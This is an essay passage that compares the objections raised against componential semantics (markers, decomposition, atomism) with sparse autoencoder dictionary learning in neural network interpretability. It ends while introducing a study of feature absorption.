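# What the failure of componential semantics predicts for dictionary learning in neural networks

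## What do word components and learned features have in common?

In componential semantics, linguists describe the meaning of each word as a combination of smaller units of meaning, called components or semantic features. For example, *woman* combines HUMAN and ADULT with the absence of MALE, and the same few components also appear in *girl*, *uncle* and *bull*. Anthropologists and linguists developed the approach in the 1940s and 1950s. From the 1960s on, other linguists, philosophers and psychologists raised objections that many people thought fatal, though some linguists still defend versions of it.

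Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for interpreting artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind AI chatbots. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers. Researchers use dictionary learning to rewrite each list as a sum of a few recurring parts, hoping that each part stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge.

Componential semantics and dictionary learning both rebuild something that seems whole from a stock of reusable parts. If the two methods are similar enough, we can use the old objections to componential semantics to predict where dictionary learning should go wrong. How similar they are depends on the details of both.

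### Componential analysis before 1963

The model for word components came from the study of speech sounds. *Preliminaries to Speech Analysis* (Jakobson, Fant and Halle, 1952) begins with a listener who hears isolated English words and has to tell *bill* from *pill*, *dill* and *mill*. Some of these differences recur in other words. *Bill* differs from *pill* as *dill* differs from *till* and as *gill* differs from *kill*. A single two-way choice, between a lax and a tense consonant, therefore distinguishes pairs of words throughout the vocabulary. Jakobson and colleagues called such a choice a distinctive feature. On this account a phoneme, the unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another, is a bundle of features that occur at the same moment. The /b/ of *bill*, for example, is non-vocalic, consonantal, diffuse, grave, oral, lax and interrupted. Jakobson and colleagues held that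 each language has a finite set of these features, and that they are "ultimate" because none of them breaks down into smaller linguistic units.

Roman Jakobson and the Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev suggested in the 1930s that the same procedure could work on meaning, according to Willems in the dictionary entry *componential analysis*. Hjelmslev's example was *ram* and *ewe*, which share the component 'sheep' but differ in 'male' versus 'female'. American anthropologists developed their own version separately, and Willems warns against conflating the two. The Europeans looked for oppositions between words within one language, while the Americans looked for the conditions an object must satisfy for a word to apply to it, and treated components as universal atoms of meaning. Later critics mainly criticized the American version.

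Componential analysis was first applied to kinship terms. The anthropologist Ward Goodenough and the linguist Floyd Lounsbury, working independently, each published an extended statement of the method in 1956. Goodenough used terms from Truk in Micronesia. Lounsbury used Pawnee terms that the nineteenth-century ethnologist Lewis Henry Morgan had recorded in Nebraska, according to the American Philosophical Society's *Pawnee materials, Floyd G. Lounsbury Papers*. Kinship suited the method because anthropologists already had a neutral notation for it. They could list the relationships that count as "uncle" (mother's brother, father's brother, father's sister's husband and so on) without using the word.

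The analyst's job is to turn such a list into a definition. Goodenough's encyclopedia article *Componential Analysis* does this for the English word *uncle*. An uncle is a relative by blood or marriage who meets five conditions: he is male, is two degrees of genealogical distance away, is not in the direct line of descent, belongs to a senior generation, and has no marriage link to the speaker outside that senior generation. The definition can be tested by changing one condition at a time, which should make *uncle* the wrong word. A relative who differs from an uncle only in sex is an *aunt*, one who differs only in distance is a *great-uncle*, and one who differs only in line of descent is a *grandfather*. A nephew fails only on generation, and a wife's uncle only on the marriage link.

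The method could also find variables that the analyst had not assumed in advance. For the kinship terms of Moala, an island in Fiji, Goodenough separated twelve terms with five variables. One was whether the number of sex differences and marriage ties along the chain of relatives was odd or even, which is not apparent from casual inspection of the data. With this variable, he no longer needed the usual explanation of such systems, which relied on marriage rules that the Moalans did not have.

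Textbooks usually teach the method with a much smaller case:

| | HUMAN | MALE | ADULT |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | + | + | + |
| woman | + | − | + |
| boy | + | + | − |
| girl | + | − | − |

*Man* is to *woman* as *boy* is to *girl*, the same kind of proportion as in phonology. Every column in the table applies to every row, an arrangement Goodenough called a paradigm. Most of the vocabulary is less tidy. Goodenough found that real kinship systems fit a paradigm only in part, since some variables matter only for some terms. He also limited the method to the criteria for applying a word, excluding what people merely associate with it, as they associate chill and rain with a cloudy sky.

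In 1963 Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor made components, which they called semantic markers, part of a general theory of how sentences get their meanings. Most of the famous objections came later.

### Neurons, superposition and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network computes an activation, a vector that may have hundreds or thousands of entries. In some layers, each entry is the output of one artificial neuron. It would be convenient if each neuron acted as a component, with one firing for Korean text and another for citations.

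Some neurons behave like that, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If the model does distinguish these four kinds of text, it probably does so through patterns across many neurons.

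The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen. A tiny network was trained to compress artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover them. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. One experiment used five features and only two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly absent, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles.

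Directions that are not at right angles interfere, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others. A non-linear step can remove these small false signals, and sparse features are rarely active at the same time. Accepting this interference is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training would therefore favour a neuron that fires for two features, even though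 nothing is in superposition.

Describing features as directions also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a feature as a direction in activation space. If so, adding the direction to an activation adds the feature, and how far the activation extends along the direction shows how strongly the feature is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith with distinguishing the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features this way, from the weak form, that they represent some of them this way.

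The best-known evidence for it is that in some networks the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". This is the same proportion as in the componential table, with a MALE direction in place of the plus and minus signs. The pattern is less reliable than the early demonstrations suggested. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on such analogies but below 30% on a larger and more varied test.

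Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples to the strong form, including networks that place the days of the week around a circle. They object that almost nothing could refute the weak form. Whether analysts find a linear feature also depends on how they describe it. Researchers searched a network trained on the board game Othello for linear representations of black and white pieces, and their readings were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When they searched for "my piece" and "your piece" instead, accuracy at one layer rose to 99%. Someone who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

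The weak form is enough for a researcher who wants only a few meaningful directions, but a dictionary that accounts for everything in the activation requires something close to the strong form.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are overlapping directions, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. In slightly simplified notation, the version that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out has an encoder, a decoder and a loss. For an activation x:

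Encoder: f(x) = ReLU(Ex + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Df(x) + c

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The output f(x) has m entries, one for each latent, and a latent is active when its entry is above zero. Each latent's row in the matrix E and entry in b determine when it is active and how strongly. Its column in D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂. The loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, plus a penalty, weighted by λ, on the total strength of the latents.

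Ideally the penalty would count the active latents. But almost no small change to the weights alters that count, so training cannot use it to adjust them, and researchers commonly penalise the sum of the strengths instead. Barez and colleagues explain that an SAE could then lower its penalty without becoming sparser, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Researchers prevent this by fixing the directions at unit length. The penalty still pushes strengths below their proper values. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths for each input.

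Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. They gave the SAEs no list of concepts. They also did not use the network's output in training, which left them free to use a latent's effect on the output as an independent check later.

### Three directions in two dimensions

A case small enough to do by hand shows what the penalty is for. Suppose that an activation has two entries and has to carry three features: citations, Arabic text and HTTP requests. Give them directions of unit length, spaced evenly around a circle:

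- citation: (1, 0)
- Arabic text: (−0.5, 0.87)
- HTTP request: (−0.5, −0.87)

Both neurons are now polysemantic. The first entry, for example, moves for all three features.

In this example, the rows of E and the columns of D are these same directions, and b and c are zero. A passage of Arabic text with strength 2 has the activation (−1, 1.73). The encoder takes the dot product of this activation with each direction and gets −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, which leaves 0, 2 and 0. The decoder then returns twice the Arabic direction, which equals the original activation.

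But 0, 2, 0 is only one of infinitely many sets of strengths that produce that activation. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the vector unchanged. Strengths of 1, 3, 1 work just as well. Both sets give the same reconstruction error but different penalties.

Now put a citation inside the Arabic passage, each with strength 1. The activation is (0.5, 0.87). The two directions point partly against each other, so each lowers the other's score, and the encoder returns 0.5, 0.5, 0. It has picked the right latents at half their strength. With λ at 0.1, the sums are as follows:

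| Activation | Strengths (citation, Arabic, HTTP) | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic alone | 0, 2, 0 (encoder's output) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Arabic alone | 1, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arabic and citation | 0.5, 0.5, 0 (encoder's output) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Arabic and citation | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the average loss over the whole corpus, so errors on rare combinations add little to it. Real activations also have far more dimensions, so they can contain a great many nearly perpendicular directions, with much less interference between any two than there is here.

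### From latent to label

The latents of a trained SAE come without labels. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active. Large dictionaries have too many latents for people to do this by hand, so a second language model does most of the work. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) describes the basic method. The researcher shows the model some texts on which the latent is strongly active and some on which it is not, and asks what the first group has in common. The answer becomes the label. To score the label, the researcher has a language model mark whether the labelled concept is present in further texts, and compares these marks with the latent's actual activity.

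Peng and colleagues list latents of very different kinds, labelled "Byzantine Empire", "Meningitis symptoms", "Two-digit numbers in the 10-20 range" and "Something that ends in 'it'". The Byzantine latent is active on French and Spanish phrases for the eastern empire as well as English ones, so it tracks something more general than an English word. The "it" latent seems to track spelling. These examples don't settle whether such labels explain anything or only name it.

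### The two projects side by side

Few published works have compared componential semantics with dictionary learning, which did not develop from semantics. Barez and colleagues trace it to neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers in the 1990s broke natural images down into sparse combinations of learned patterns. The pairings below are therefore inferences from how each method works.

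| Componential analysis | Dictionary learning |
|---|---|
| Component, such as MALE | Latent: a rule for when it is active, plus a direction |
| Lexical entry: the components of one word | The set of latents active on one token, with their strengths |
| Combination rule: all the components must hold together | Vector addition: the directions add up, weighted by strength |
| Gloss: the analyst's name for a component | Label: a description drawn from the texts that activate a latent |

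Researchers in both fields also hoped to find a fundamental set of units. Leask and colleagues call a unique and complete set of indivisible units "canonical", and they report that earlier researchers thought a large enough SAE might find one. Jakobson had much the same hope for his "ultimate" units of sound. Researchers in both fields also questioned early on whether their units were more than a convenient description. By the early 1960s, anthropologists were arguing over whether an elegant table of kinship components had any "psychological reality" for the people who used the terms. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and they decline to take a side.

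Word components and learned features differ greatly, and the differences determine which objections to componential semantics also apply to dictionary learning. Analysts chose components by hand, whereas latents are learned in training. A component is all-or-nothing, so *uncle* no longer applies without MALE. A latent has a strength, and removing it changes the sum by an amount that may or may not affect what the network does next. Components belong to words, while latents belong to a stretch of text in context, so "bank" beside a river and "bank" beside a loan can activate different ones. SAE training also doesn't separate the criteria for using a word from mere association. Goodenough excluded chill and rain when he defined *cloudy*, but an SAE has to reconstruct whatever is in the activation.

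Word components and learned features are also economical in different ways. Goodenough described twelve Moalan terms with five variables, so he needed fewer variables than terms. Bricken and colleagues used up to 256 times as many latents as neurons, and their dictionary is economical because few latents are active at once. An objection that components are too few to capture the richness of meaning would have little force against dictionary learning, which can always add more latents. But adding latents creates another problem, because broad ones tend to split into narrower ones.

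An objection to componential semantics yields a prediction about dictionary learning only if dictionary learning shares the premise that the objection attacks. The first step is therefore to identify that premise and check whether it is shared. If it is, the objection should imply something that researchers can observe in trained SAEs, and the last step is to look for it. If the predicted problem does not appear, the objection may have been weaker than its proponents thought, though a result about networks cannot by itself settle anything about human word meaning.

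Wierzbicka (2016), in *Back to 'Mother' and 'Father'*, objects to defining kin terms through abstractions such as "lineality", which many speakers could not express in their own language. She cites the anthropologist David Kronenfeld, who points out that people work out lineality from fatherhood and not the other way round. This challenges the assumption that analysts may supply the vocabulary for the parts of a word's meaning. Dictionary learning avoids that assumption for its directions, which come from training, but relies on it for their labels, which are short phrases in a human language. Problems should therefore appear at the labelling stage, as latents that respond consistently to something people have no ready description for. Barez and colleagues accept that networks may hold such concepts. They add that most interpretability research concentrates on concepts people readily understand,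 so the cases that would test this prediction are the least studied.

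## How did Katz and Fodor build word meanings from markers?

A table of kinship components defines words one at a time and doesn't explain how their meanings combine in a sentence. Katz and Fodor (1963) aimed to explain this in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*. They described the form that a theory of meaning should take, using English for their examples, but did not try to write a dictionary of English.

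They began from the fact that people understand sentences they have never met before. A speaker has heard a finite number of sentences but can understand indefinitely many, so the speaker must know rules for working out a new sentence from familiar parts. Katz and Fodor called the task of stating these rules the projection problem. Grammar solves some of it. To find out what grammar leaves over, they imagined an anonymous letter that contains one sentence and no clue to its setting. Some of the people who receive it speak English. Others have a perfect grammar of English but do not speak the language. Whatever only the English speakers can do with the letter is what semantics has to explain:

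- **Ambiguity.** *The bill is large* may be about an invoice or a beak. If the sentence goes on *but need not be paid*, only the invoice is left.
- **Anomaly.** *The paint is silent* is odd and *The paint is wet* is not, although their grammar is the same.
- **Paraphrase.** *The oculist examined me* means the same as *The eye doctor examined me*.

### The entry for "bachelor"

The theory has two parts, a dictionary and a set of projection rules that combine its entries. Each entry is a tree. Katz and Fodor's example, *bachelor*, has four senses:

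```
bachelor
└─ noun
   ├─ (Human)
   │  ├─ (Male)
   │  │  ├─ [who has never married]
   │  │  └─ [young knight serving under the standard of another knight]
   │  └─ [who has the first or lowest academic degree]
   └─ (Animal)
      └─ (Male)
         └─ [young fur seal when without a mate during the breeding time]
```

Each path from top to bottom is one sense. The unbracketed label *noun* is a grammatical marker, which gives the part of speech. Semantic markers, in round brackets, are the components that recur across the vocabulary. Distinguishers, in square brackets, give what is specific to a single sense.

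If the theory dropped the contrast between the markers (Male) and (Female), it would treat *aunt* and *uncle*, *bride* and *groom*, and *cow* and *bull* as synonyms. Dropping the distinguisher about the fur seal would remove only one sense of one word and that sense's links to its synonyms.

Only markers can help resolve an ambiguity, because the projection rules ignore what is inside a distinguisher. This caused a problem with *The old bachelor finally died*. Speakers do not take the sentence to be about the knight, who is young by definition, but the tree above puts his youth in a distinguisher. Katz and Fodor therefore added a marker (Young) and moved the information there. They would accept a new marker only if it explained enough to justify the extra complexity. The linguist Dwight Bolinger soon attacked the division between markers and distinguishers, arguing that the contents of any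 distinguisher could be moved into markers in the same way.

### Four readings of one sentence

Many entries also carry a selection restriction, a condition that a neighbouring word has to meet. One old sense of *honest* is "chaste", and Katz and Fodor allowed it only with a noun whose path contains both (Human) and (Female).

Their worked example is *The man hits the colorful ball*. The rules start with the smallest phrases and move up the grammatical tree. Grammar has already removed one sense of *ball*, the game in *He plays ball*, because it is not a concrete noun. Three senses remain: a dance, which carries the marker (Social Activity), and a round object and a cannonball, which both carry (Physical Object). *Colorful* has two senses. "Brightly coloured" requires a physical object or a social activity, and "vivid or picturesque" requires an aesthetic object or a social activity. That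 makes six combinations, of which four survive:

| | Dance | Round object | Cannonball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightly coloured | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Vivid, picturesque | allowed | blocked | blocked |

For each allowed pair, the rule takes the noun's path, adds the adjective's markers below the noun's own, and joins the two distinguishers. The next step adds *the*, which removes none of these combinations.

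The verb *hits* also has two senses, "collides with" and "strikes with a blow or missile". Both require a physical object to be hit, which rules out the two readings in which the ball is a dance. The two remaining readings combine with the two senses of *hits* to give four readings of the verb phrase. Adding *the man* last eliminates none of them, because its path includes (Physical Object) and (Human), so he can either collide with things or strike them. The theory therefore predicts that the sentence has four readings, none of which involves a dance.

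If the rules allow no combination of senses, the phrase is anomalous. *Spinster insecticide* fails because *spinster* used as an adjective can only modify a noun marked (Human). The rules also delete from an adjective any information the noun already contains. In *unmarried bachelor* they delete the whole meaning of *unmarried*, and Katz and Fodor used this to explain why the phrase sounds redundant and *Bachelors are unmarried* sounds empty.

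Katz and Fodor insisted that every step of this procedure be mechanical, because a theory that needed a speaker's intuition at some step would assume the ability it was supposed to explain. The linguist Uriel Weinreich later objected that the projection rules don't preserve how the parts of a sentence are related.

### Horse shoes and alligator shoes

Markers cannot settle every ambiguity. "Alligator shoes" are shoes made from alligator skin, while "horse shoes" are shoes for horses, but the grammar allows both readings of each phrase. People choose the right one because they know that horses wear shoes and alligators do not, and they know which skins shoemakers use.

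Katz and Fodor thought that practically any fact could settle some ambiguity. They had convinced themselves of this by playing a party game in which one player supplied an obscure fact and the others tried to construct a sentence that it would disambiguate. A theory that explained how speakers choose between readings would therefore have to contain everything they know about the world. Katz and Fodor saw no serious possibility of systematising so much, and such a theory could not separate knowledge of English from other knowledge about the world. They therefore limited semantics to the readings that a sentence has in isolation.

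This limit requires a border between what words mean and what is true of the world. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) had already argued, also using the example of *bachelor*, that nobody had drawn one. *No unmarried man is married* is true by logic alone. *No bachelor is married* becomes the same truth if we may replace *bachelor* with its synonym *unmarried man*, so we need to know what makes two expressions synonyms. A dictionary doesn't help, because its author only reports synonymies that already exist. Nor is it enough that we can exchange two expressions without making a true sentence false, because *creature with a heart* and *creature with a kidney* may apply to exactly the same animals and still differ in meaning. We could require that the exchange also work in sentences that begin with *necessarily*. Quine replied that we understand *necessarily*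 in the required sense only if we already know which truths hold by meaning alone, which was the original question.

Katz and Fodor's deletion rule identifies *Bachelors are unmarried* as empty without using the word *necessarily*, but it finds only what somebody has put into the dictionary. Quine could still ask why that information belongs there and other facts about bachelors do not. Katz and Fodor would have pointed to how they tested the dictionary and its rules together, by whether the results matched speakers' judgements of ambiguity, anomaly and paraphrase.

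But those judgements may themselves depend on facts about the world. Katz and Fodor attributed the oddity of *The paint is silent* to meaning, but they classed *Joe jumped higher than the Empire State Building* as an example that depends on knowledge of the world. It is hard to see why knowing that paint makes no sound should be part of knowing English if knowing that buildings don't move is not.

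### Latents on both sides of the border

Quine's objection attacks a border that dictionary learning does not need, since an SAE has to reconstruct spelling and fact along with meaning. Latents should therefore ignore the border, and several that Bricken and colleagues published do:

- One is active on the token "P" at the start of words such as *pattern*, so it tracks spelling.
- One is active mainly on *the* in mathematical prose and raises the probability of nouns such as *denominator*. It combines a word form, a topic and a grammatical expectation.
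- One predicts the *19* in *COVID-19*, which is a fact about a name.
- One raises the probability of places in Australia, but only where the grammar calls for a place.
- One is active on *pone*, an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and predicts the full stop that follows it.

These examples come from a very small language model, and the researchers chose them because they were striking, but they still show that the method does not separate meaning from fact. Quine's objection therefore no longer applies to latents, though it could apply when researchers label them. From a label such as "Australia", we cannot tell whether the latent tracks the word, the country or the kind of word that comes next.

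Katz and Fodor's own argument is harder to avoid. They expected a theory with no border between knowledge of language and knowledge of the world to need an entry for practically everything, and dictionary learning has no such border. If they were right, we should find that the dictionary has no natural size and that each improvement requires adding more latents than the one before.

Bricken and colleagues report something close to this. They replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the layer's contribution to predicting the next token survived. The share rose from 79% with 4,096 latents to 94.5% with 131,072, 32 times as many. They expect a long tail in which more and more latents are needed to explain what remains. The evidence so far fits the prediction, but two dictionaries can't establish the shape of the curve, and a long tail might still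 end.

### Atoms and molecules

Katz and Fodor wrote that markers and distinguishers break a sense down into "atomic concepts", and they put the semantic marker on a par with the atom and the gene. On this view, (Human) is a theoretical construct that only borrows its name from the English word *human*. The philosopher David Lewis rejected this and held that assigning markers only translates English into another language.

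Keith Begley, in *Atomism and semantics in the philosophy of Jerrold Katz*, follows the comparison through Katz's later work. In 1964 Katz likened the analysis of a word to a chemical formula, which shows a molecule's atoms and how they are bonded. Two years later he illustrated this with a diagram of ethyl alcohol. Begley suspects, on circumstantial evidence, that the idea came from the logician Gottlob Frege, who wrote in 1892 that logically simple things, like most chemical elements, can be discovered only through scientific work.

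By 1971 Katz was calling his approach Democritean, after Democritus, the Greek philosopher who explained the visible behaviour of matter by invisible particles. Physicists could study diffusion and expansion without first saying what matter was. Similarly, Katz divided the question "What is meaning?" into fifteen narrower ones about synonymy, contradiction, ambiguity and the like, and he considered semantic parts justified if they helped to answer these.

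He also argued that meanings must have parts. A theory that gives each sense a number and no internal structure can record that *open* differs in meaning from both *closed* and *destroy*, but not that only *open* and *closed* are opposites. Internal structure can also let us check inferences by inspecting the meanings. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning*, chasing implies following because the tree for *follow* is part of the tree for *chase*.

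Interpretability researchers have borrowed from chemistry too. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, an article about an image-recognition network, compares sorting neurons into groups to the "chemical solitaire" that Dmitri Mendeleev is said to have played with cards for the elements. The 2020 essay *Zoom In* calls features "the fundamental unit of neural networks", in a set of claims it describes as deliberately speculative. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still uses this vocabulary, proposing a framework based on an "atomic interpretable unit".

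### What the critics attacked

Later critics of componential semantics attacked six commitments, not all of them equally explicit in the 1963 paper. Interpretability researchers have made some of the same commitments, usually in a weaker form:

| Commitment | Katz and Fodor's version | Interpretability researchers' version |
|---|---|---|
| A finite stock | One general list supplies the markers for every language | Bricken and colleagues link a "finite, discrete set" of features to a strong form of the superposition hypothesis |
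| Indivisible parts | Senses decompose into "atomic concepts" | *Zoom In* calls features fundamental; Leask and colleagues deny that SAE latents are atomic |
| One correct analysis | Of two theories that fit the evidence, prefer the one with fewer markers | Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features" |
| Defining conditions | Each sense is a fixed path, and restrictions are necessary and sufficient for combining words | Bricken and colleagues test whether a latent and its concept usually occur together |
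| Combination by rule | Projection rules | The decoder's weighted sum |
| Reality in the mind | The theory describes what speakers know | *Zoom In* asserts that features are real parts of networks; Bricken and colleagues are agnostic |

The only one of these assumptions built into a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is that parts combine by rule. A researcher can train an SAE and find it useful without believing that the stock of parts is finite or that the parts are indivisible.

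The word "usually" makes a large difference to the fourth commitment, because it allows exceptions that a component in a definition cannot have. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The match was good but inexact. The latent was sometimes active on other text, and it missed some instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", on which a different Arabic latent was active.

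Dictionary learning is in one respect more ambitious than Katz and Fodor's project. Katz and Fodor denied that any mechanical procedure could construct a dictionary from speakers' behaviour. They wrote that every proposal for such a procedure had failed, and they believed that failure was inevitable. They hoped only for a way to choose between two dictionaries that people had already written. SAE training is a mechanical procedure for constructing a dictionary, although it works from activations rather than behaviour.

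From 1977, Katz moved towards the view that a language is an abstract object, distinct from anyone's knowledge of it, so a theory of meaning no longer had to describe what goes on in speakers' minds. Researchers who want to know how a particular network works cannot drop this requirement, because they need to describe what goes on inside that network.

Katz also qualified the idea of indivisible parts. In 1986 he agreed with Ludwig Wittgenstein that nothing is simple or composite in an absolute sense, but replied that this had never stopped physicists from looking for the components of matter. He thought analysis should go as far as is needed to state true laws about the properties of sentences, and no further. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers who don't want to search for better units to choose the size of SAE that suits the task. But Katz could still expect a single stopping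 point because he had one inquiry in mind, while SAEs serve many tasks that may each need a different stopping point.

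## Does decomposition ever reach a smallest part?

Chemical reactions can break ethyl alcohol down into carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, but no further. The "atomic concepts" of Katz and Fodor (1963) need a similar end point, but Bolinger (1965) argued in *The atomization of meaning* that their method does not supply one.

### Emptying the distinguisher

In their analysis of *bachelor*, Katz and Fodor had moved the young knight's age from a distinguisher into a marker, and Bolinger did the same with features of the fur seal. *Phocine* means "of seals", so *the phocine bachelor* can only be the seal, and the dictionary needs a marker (Phocine) to explain how listeners know this. *The hairless bachelor* cannot be the seal, so the dictionary also needs a marker (Hirsute).

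The same method works on the other senses of *bachelor*. In *The bachelor brought his wife to the ceremony*, listeners rule out the sense "man who has never married", so "never married" has to become a marker. Somebody can write a sentence in which any given piece of information in a distinguisher resolves an ambiguity, and Katz and Fodor's own party game had shown how easy such sentences are to write. Everything in a distinguisher can therefore be moved into markers, and the procedure has no rule for when to stop.

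Katz and Fodor require a new marker to justify its added complexity, but this only partly limits the number of markers, because a linguist who studied conversations between seal hunters would apply the requirement differently. The number also depends on how the theory arranges the markers. Bolinger pointed out that the knight and the graduate both hold a low rank. One marker, (Inferior), can cover both if the theory fixes an order, so that (Inferior) means one thing below a marker for nobility and another below a marker for academic degrees. Without a fixed order, each sense needs its own, more specific marker.

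Sell's *On Word Meaning* extended the criticism to the markers themselves. Katz's later theory has redundancy rules, under which anything marked (Male) is also marked (Animate) and (Physical Object). Sell took this to show that markers break down into other markers and are "no more atomic than the words" that name them. That doesn't follow, because one property can imply another without containing it. Whatever is red takes up space, but taking up space is not obviously part of what *red* means. The difference between implying and containing matters a great deal for trained dictionaries.

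### What is left of a horse

An analyst who decides to stop decomposing is left with an unanalyzed remainder. Removing (Physical Object), (Living) and (Animal) from *horse* leaves whatever distinguishes a horse from a cow, since a cow has all three features too. The obvious name for this remainder is EQUINE, which means "of horses", so the analysis has listed what horses share with other things without explaining what makes them horses.

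Decomposing a word into components usually leaves a residue of meaning that the components don't capture. Kinship terms are mostly an exception, since nothing seems to be left of *uncle* after Goodenough's five conditions. Katz and Fodor kept the residue in the distinguisher. If we follow Bolinger and turn it into markers, each new marker applies to fewer words than the last, and a marker that applies to only one word just restates that word's meaning.

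Fodor eventually abandoned the theory he had helped to write. By 1998 he held that most concepts expressed by a single word have no parts. On this view, called conceptual atomism, BROWN HORSE is built from BROWN and HORSE, but HORSE is not built from anything. He argued for it mainly by criticizing the alternatives. Decades of work had produced very few good definitions, and he thought the rival accounts of a concept's inner structure also failed. Salo's *Lexical Atomism and the Principle of (Psycho)semantic Compositionality* also argues that unstructured atoms may be more plausible than prototypes, networks or definitions.

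If a concept has no parts, as atomism holds, people cannot learn it by assembling them, and Fodor was prepared to conclude that a great many concepts are innate. Stringer (2012) rejects this, citing an experiment on locative verbs, which describe putting things in places. Young children's sentences already followed the principles that link a verb's meaning to its grammar, which Stringer takes as evidence that verb meanings have components.

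Linguists still disagree about whether decomposition reaches a smallest part. Engelberg (2011), in *Lexical decomposition*, treats the question as one of the foundational issues of the field, along with the search for semantic primitives. Some linguists don't need an answer, because they use decomposition as a tool and can stop wherever it is useful. Geeraerts (2006), in *Prototype Theory*, holds that nobody can describe meanings without some kind of decomposition, and keeps it as a heuristic.

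Katz wanted decomposition to be more than a tool, but he did not promise a list of atoms in advance. According to Begley, he thought theorists could identify the simple markers only as dictionary entries came to require them. He quoted Frege's remark that a thing may have to "count as simple for the time being". This position answers Bolinger's complaint that no stopping point is in sight. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because if someone divides a supposed atom, Katz can say that the real atoms are one level further down.

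### Three forecasts for larger dictionaries

Bolinger's objection is a problem only for researchers who hope that the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are canonical units. A single dictionary gives them little evidence, because someone chose its width before training. Testing this hope requires comparing dictionaries of different widths trained on the same activations, and trying to break the latents into parts. None of the three positions was about neural networks, so the forecasts below are inferences from them.

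| Position | Larger dictionaries | Breaking up single latents |
|---|---|---|
| Bolinger: no floor | Narrower latents appear at every width | The parts break up again |
| Katz: a floor | Beyond some width, the same latents keep returning | The latents at the floor do not break up |
| Fodor: word-sized atoms | Splitting stops at latents for single concepts, such as horses | Much of each such latent is left over |

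Bolinger's forecast seems at first to be right. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 text that encodes ordinary characters. This is called feature splitting, and it resembles the fur seal example.

### Six latents or nine

However, a dictionary can split even when the network has a small, fixed set of features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

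When an activation contains both "blue" and "square", the sparsity penalty is lower for a single "blue square" latent than for two separate latents, so training favors the compound even though it adds no information. Suppose that the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and that each feature has strength 1. Separate latents reconstruct the activation with strengths 1 and 1, so the penalty applies to a total of 2. A "blue square" latent, whose direction has unit length and lies halfway between the two, gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

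The gap widens with each added property. If the shapes also come in three sizes, nine simple latents can describe every combination with three active at a time and a total strength of 3, while 27 compound latents can do it with one active and a strength of 1.73. Someone who saw only the dictionaries grow from 9 latents to 27 might conclude that the features had no smallest parts.

Katz and Fodor preferred fewer markers in the whole inventory, a criterion that would have favoured the six latents. The SAE's penalty counts only the latents active on one input, so it favours compounds whenever the dictionary is wide enough to include them. Counting latents at different widths therefore cannot test Bolinger's forecast until we know how many of the new latents are compounds.

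### The letter S and the word "short"

Even without spare latents, an SAE can fail to find the simple features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues showed this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using the first letters of words, where the right answer is never in doubt. They tested Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, whose first letter the model had to supply.

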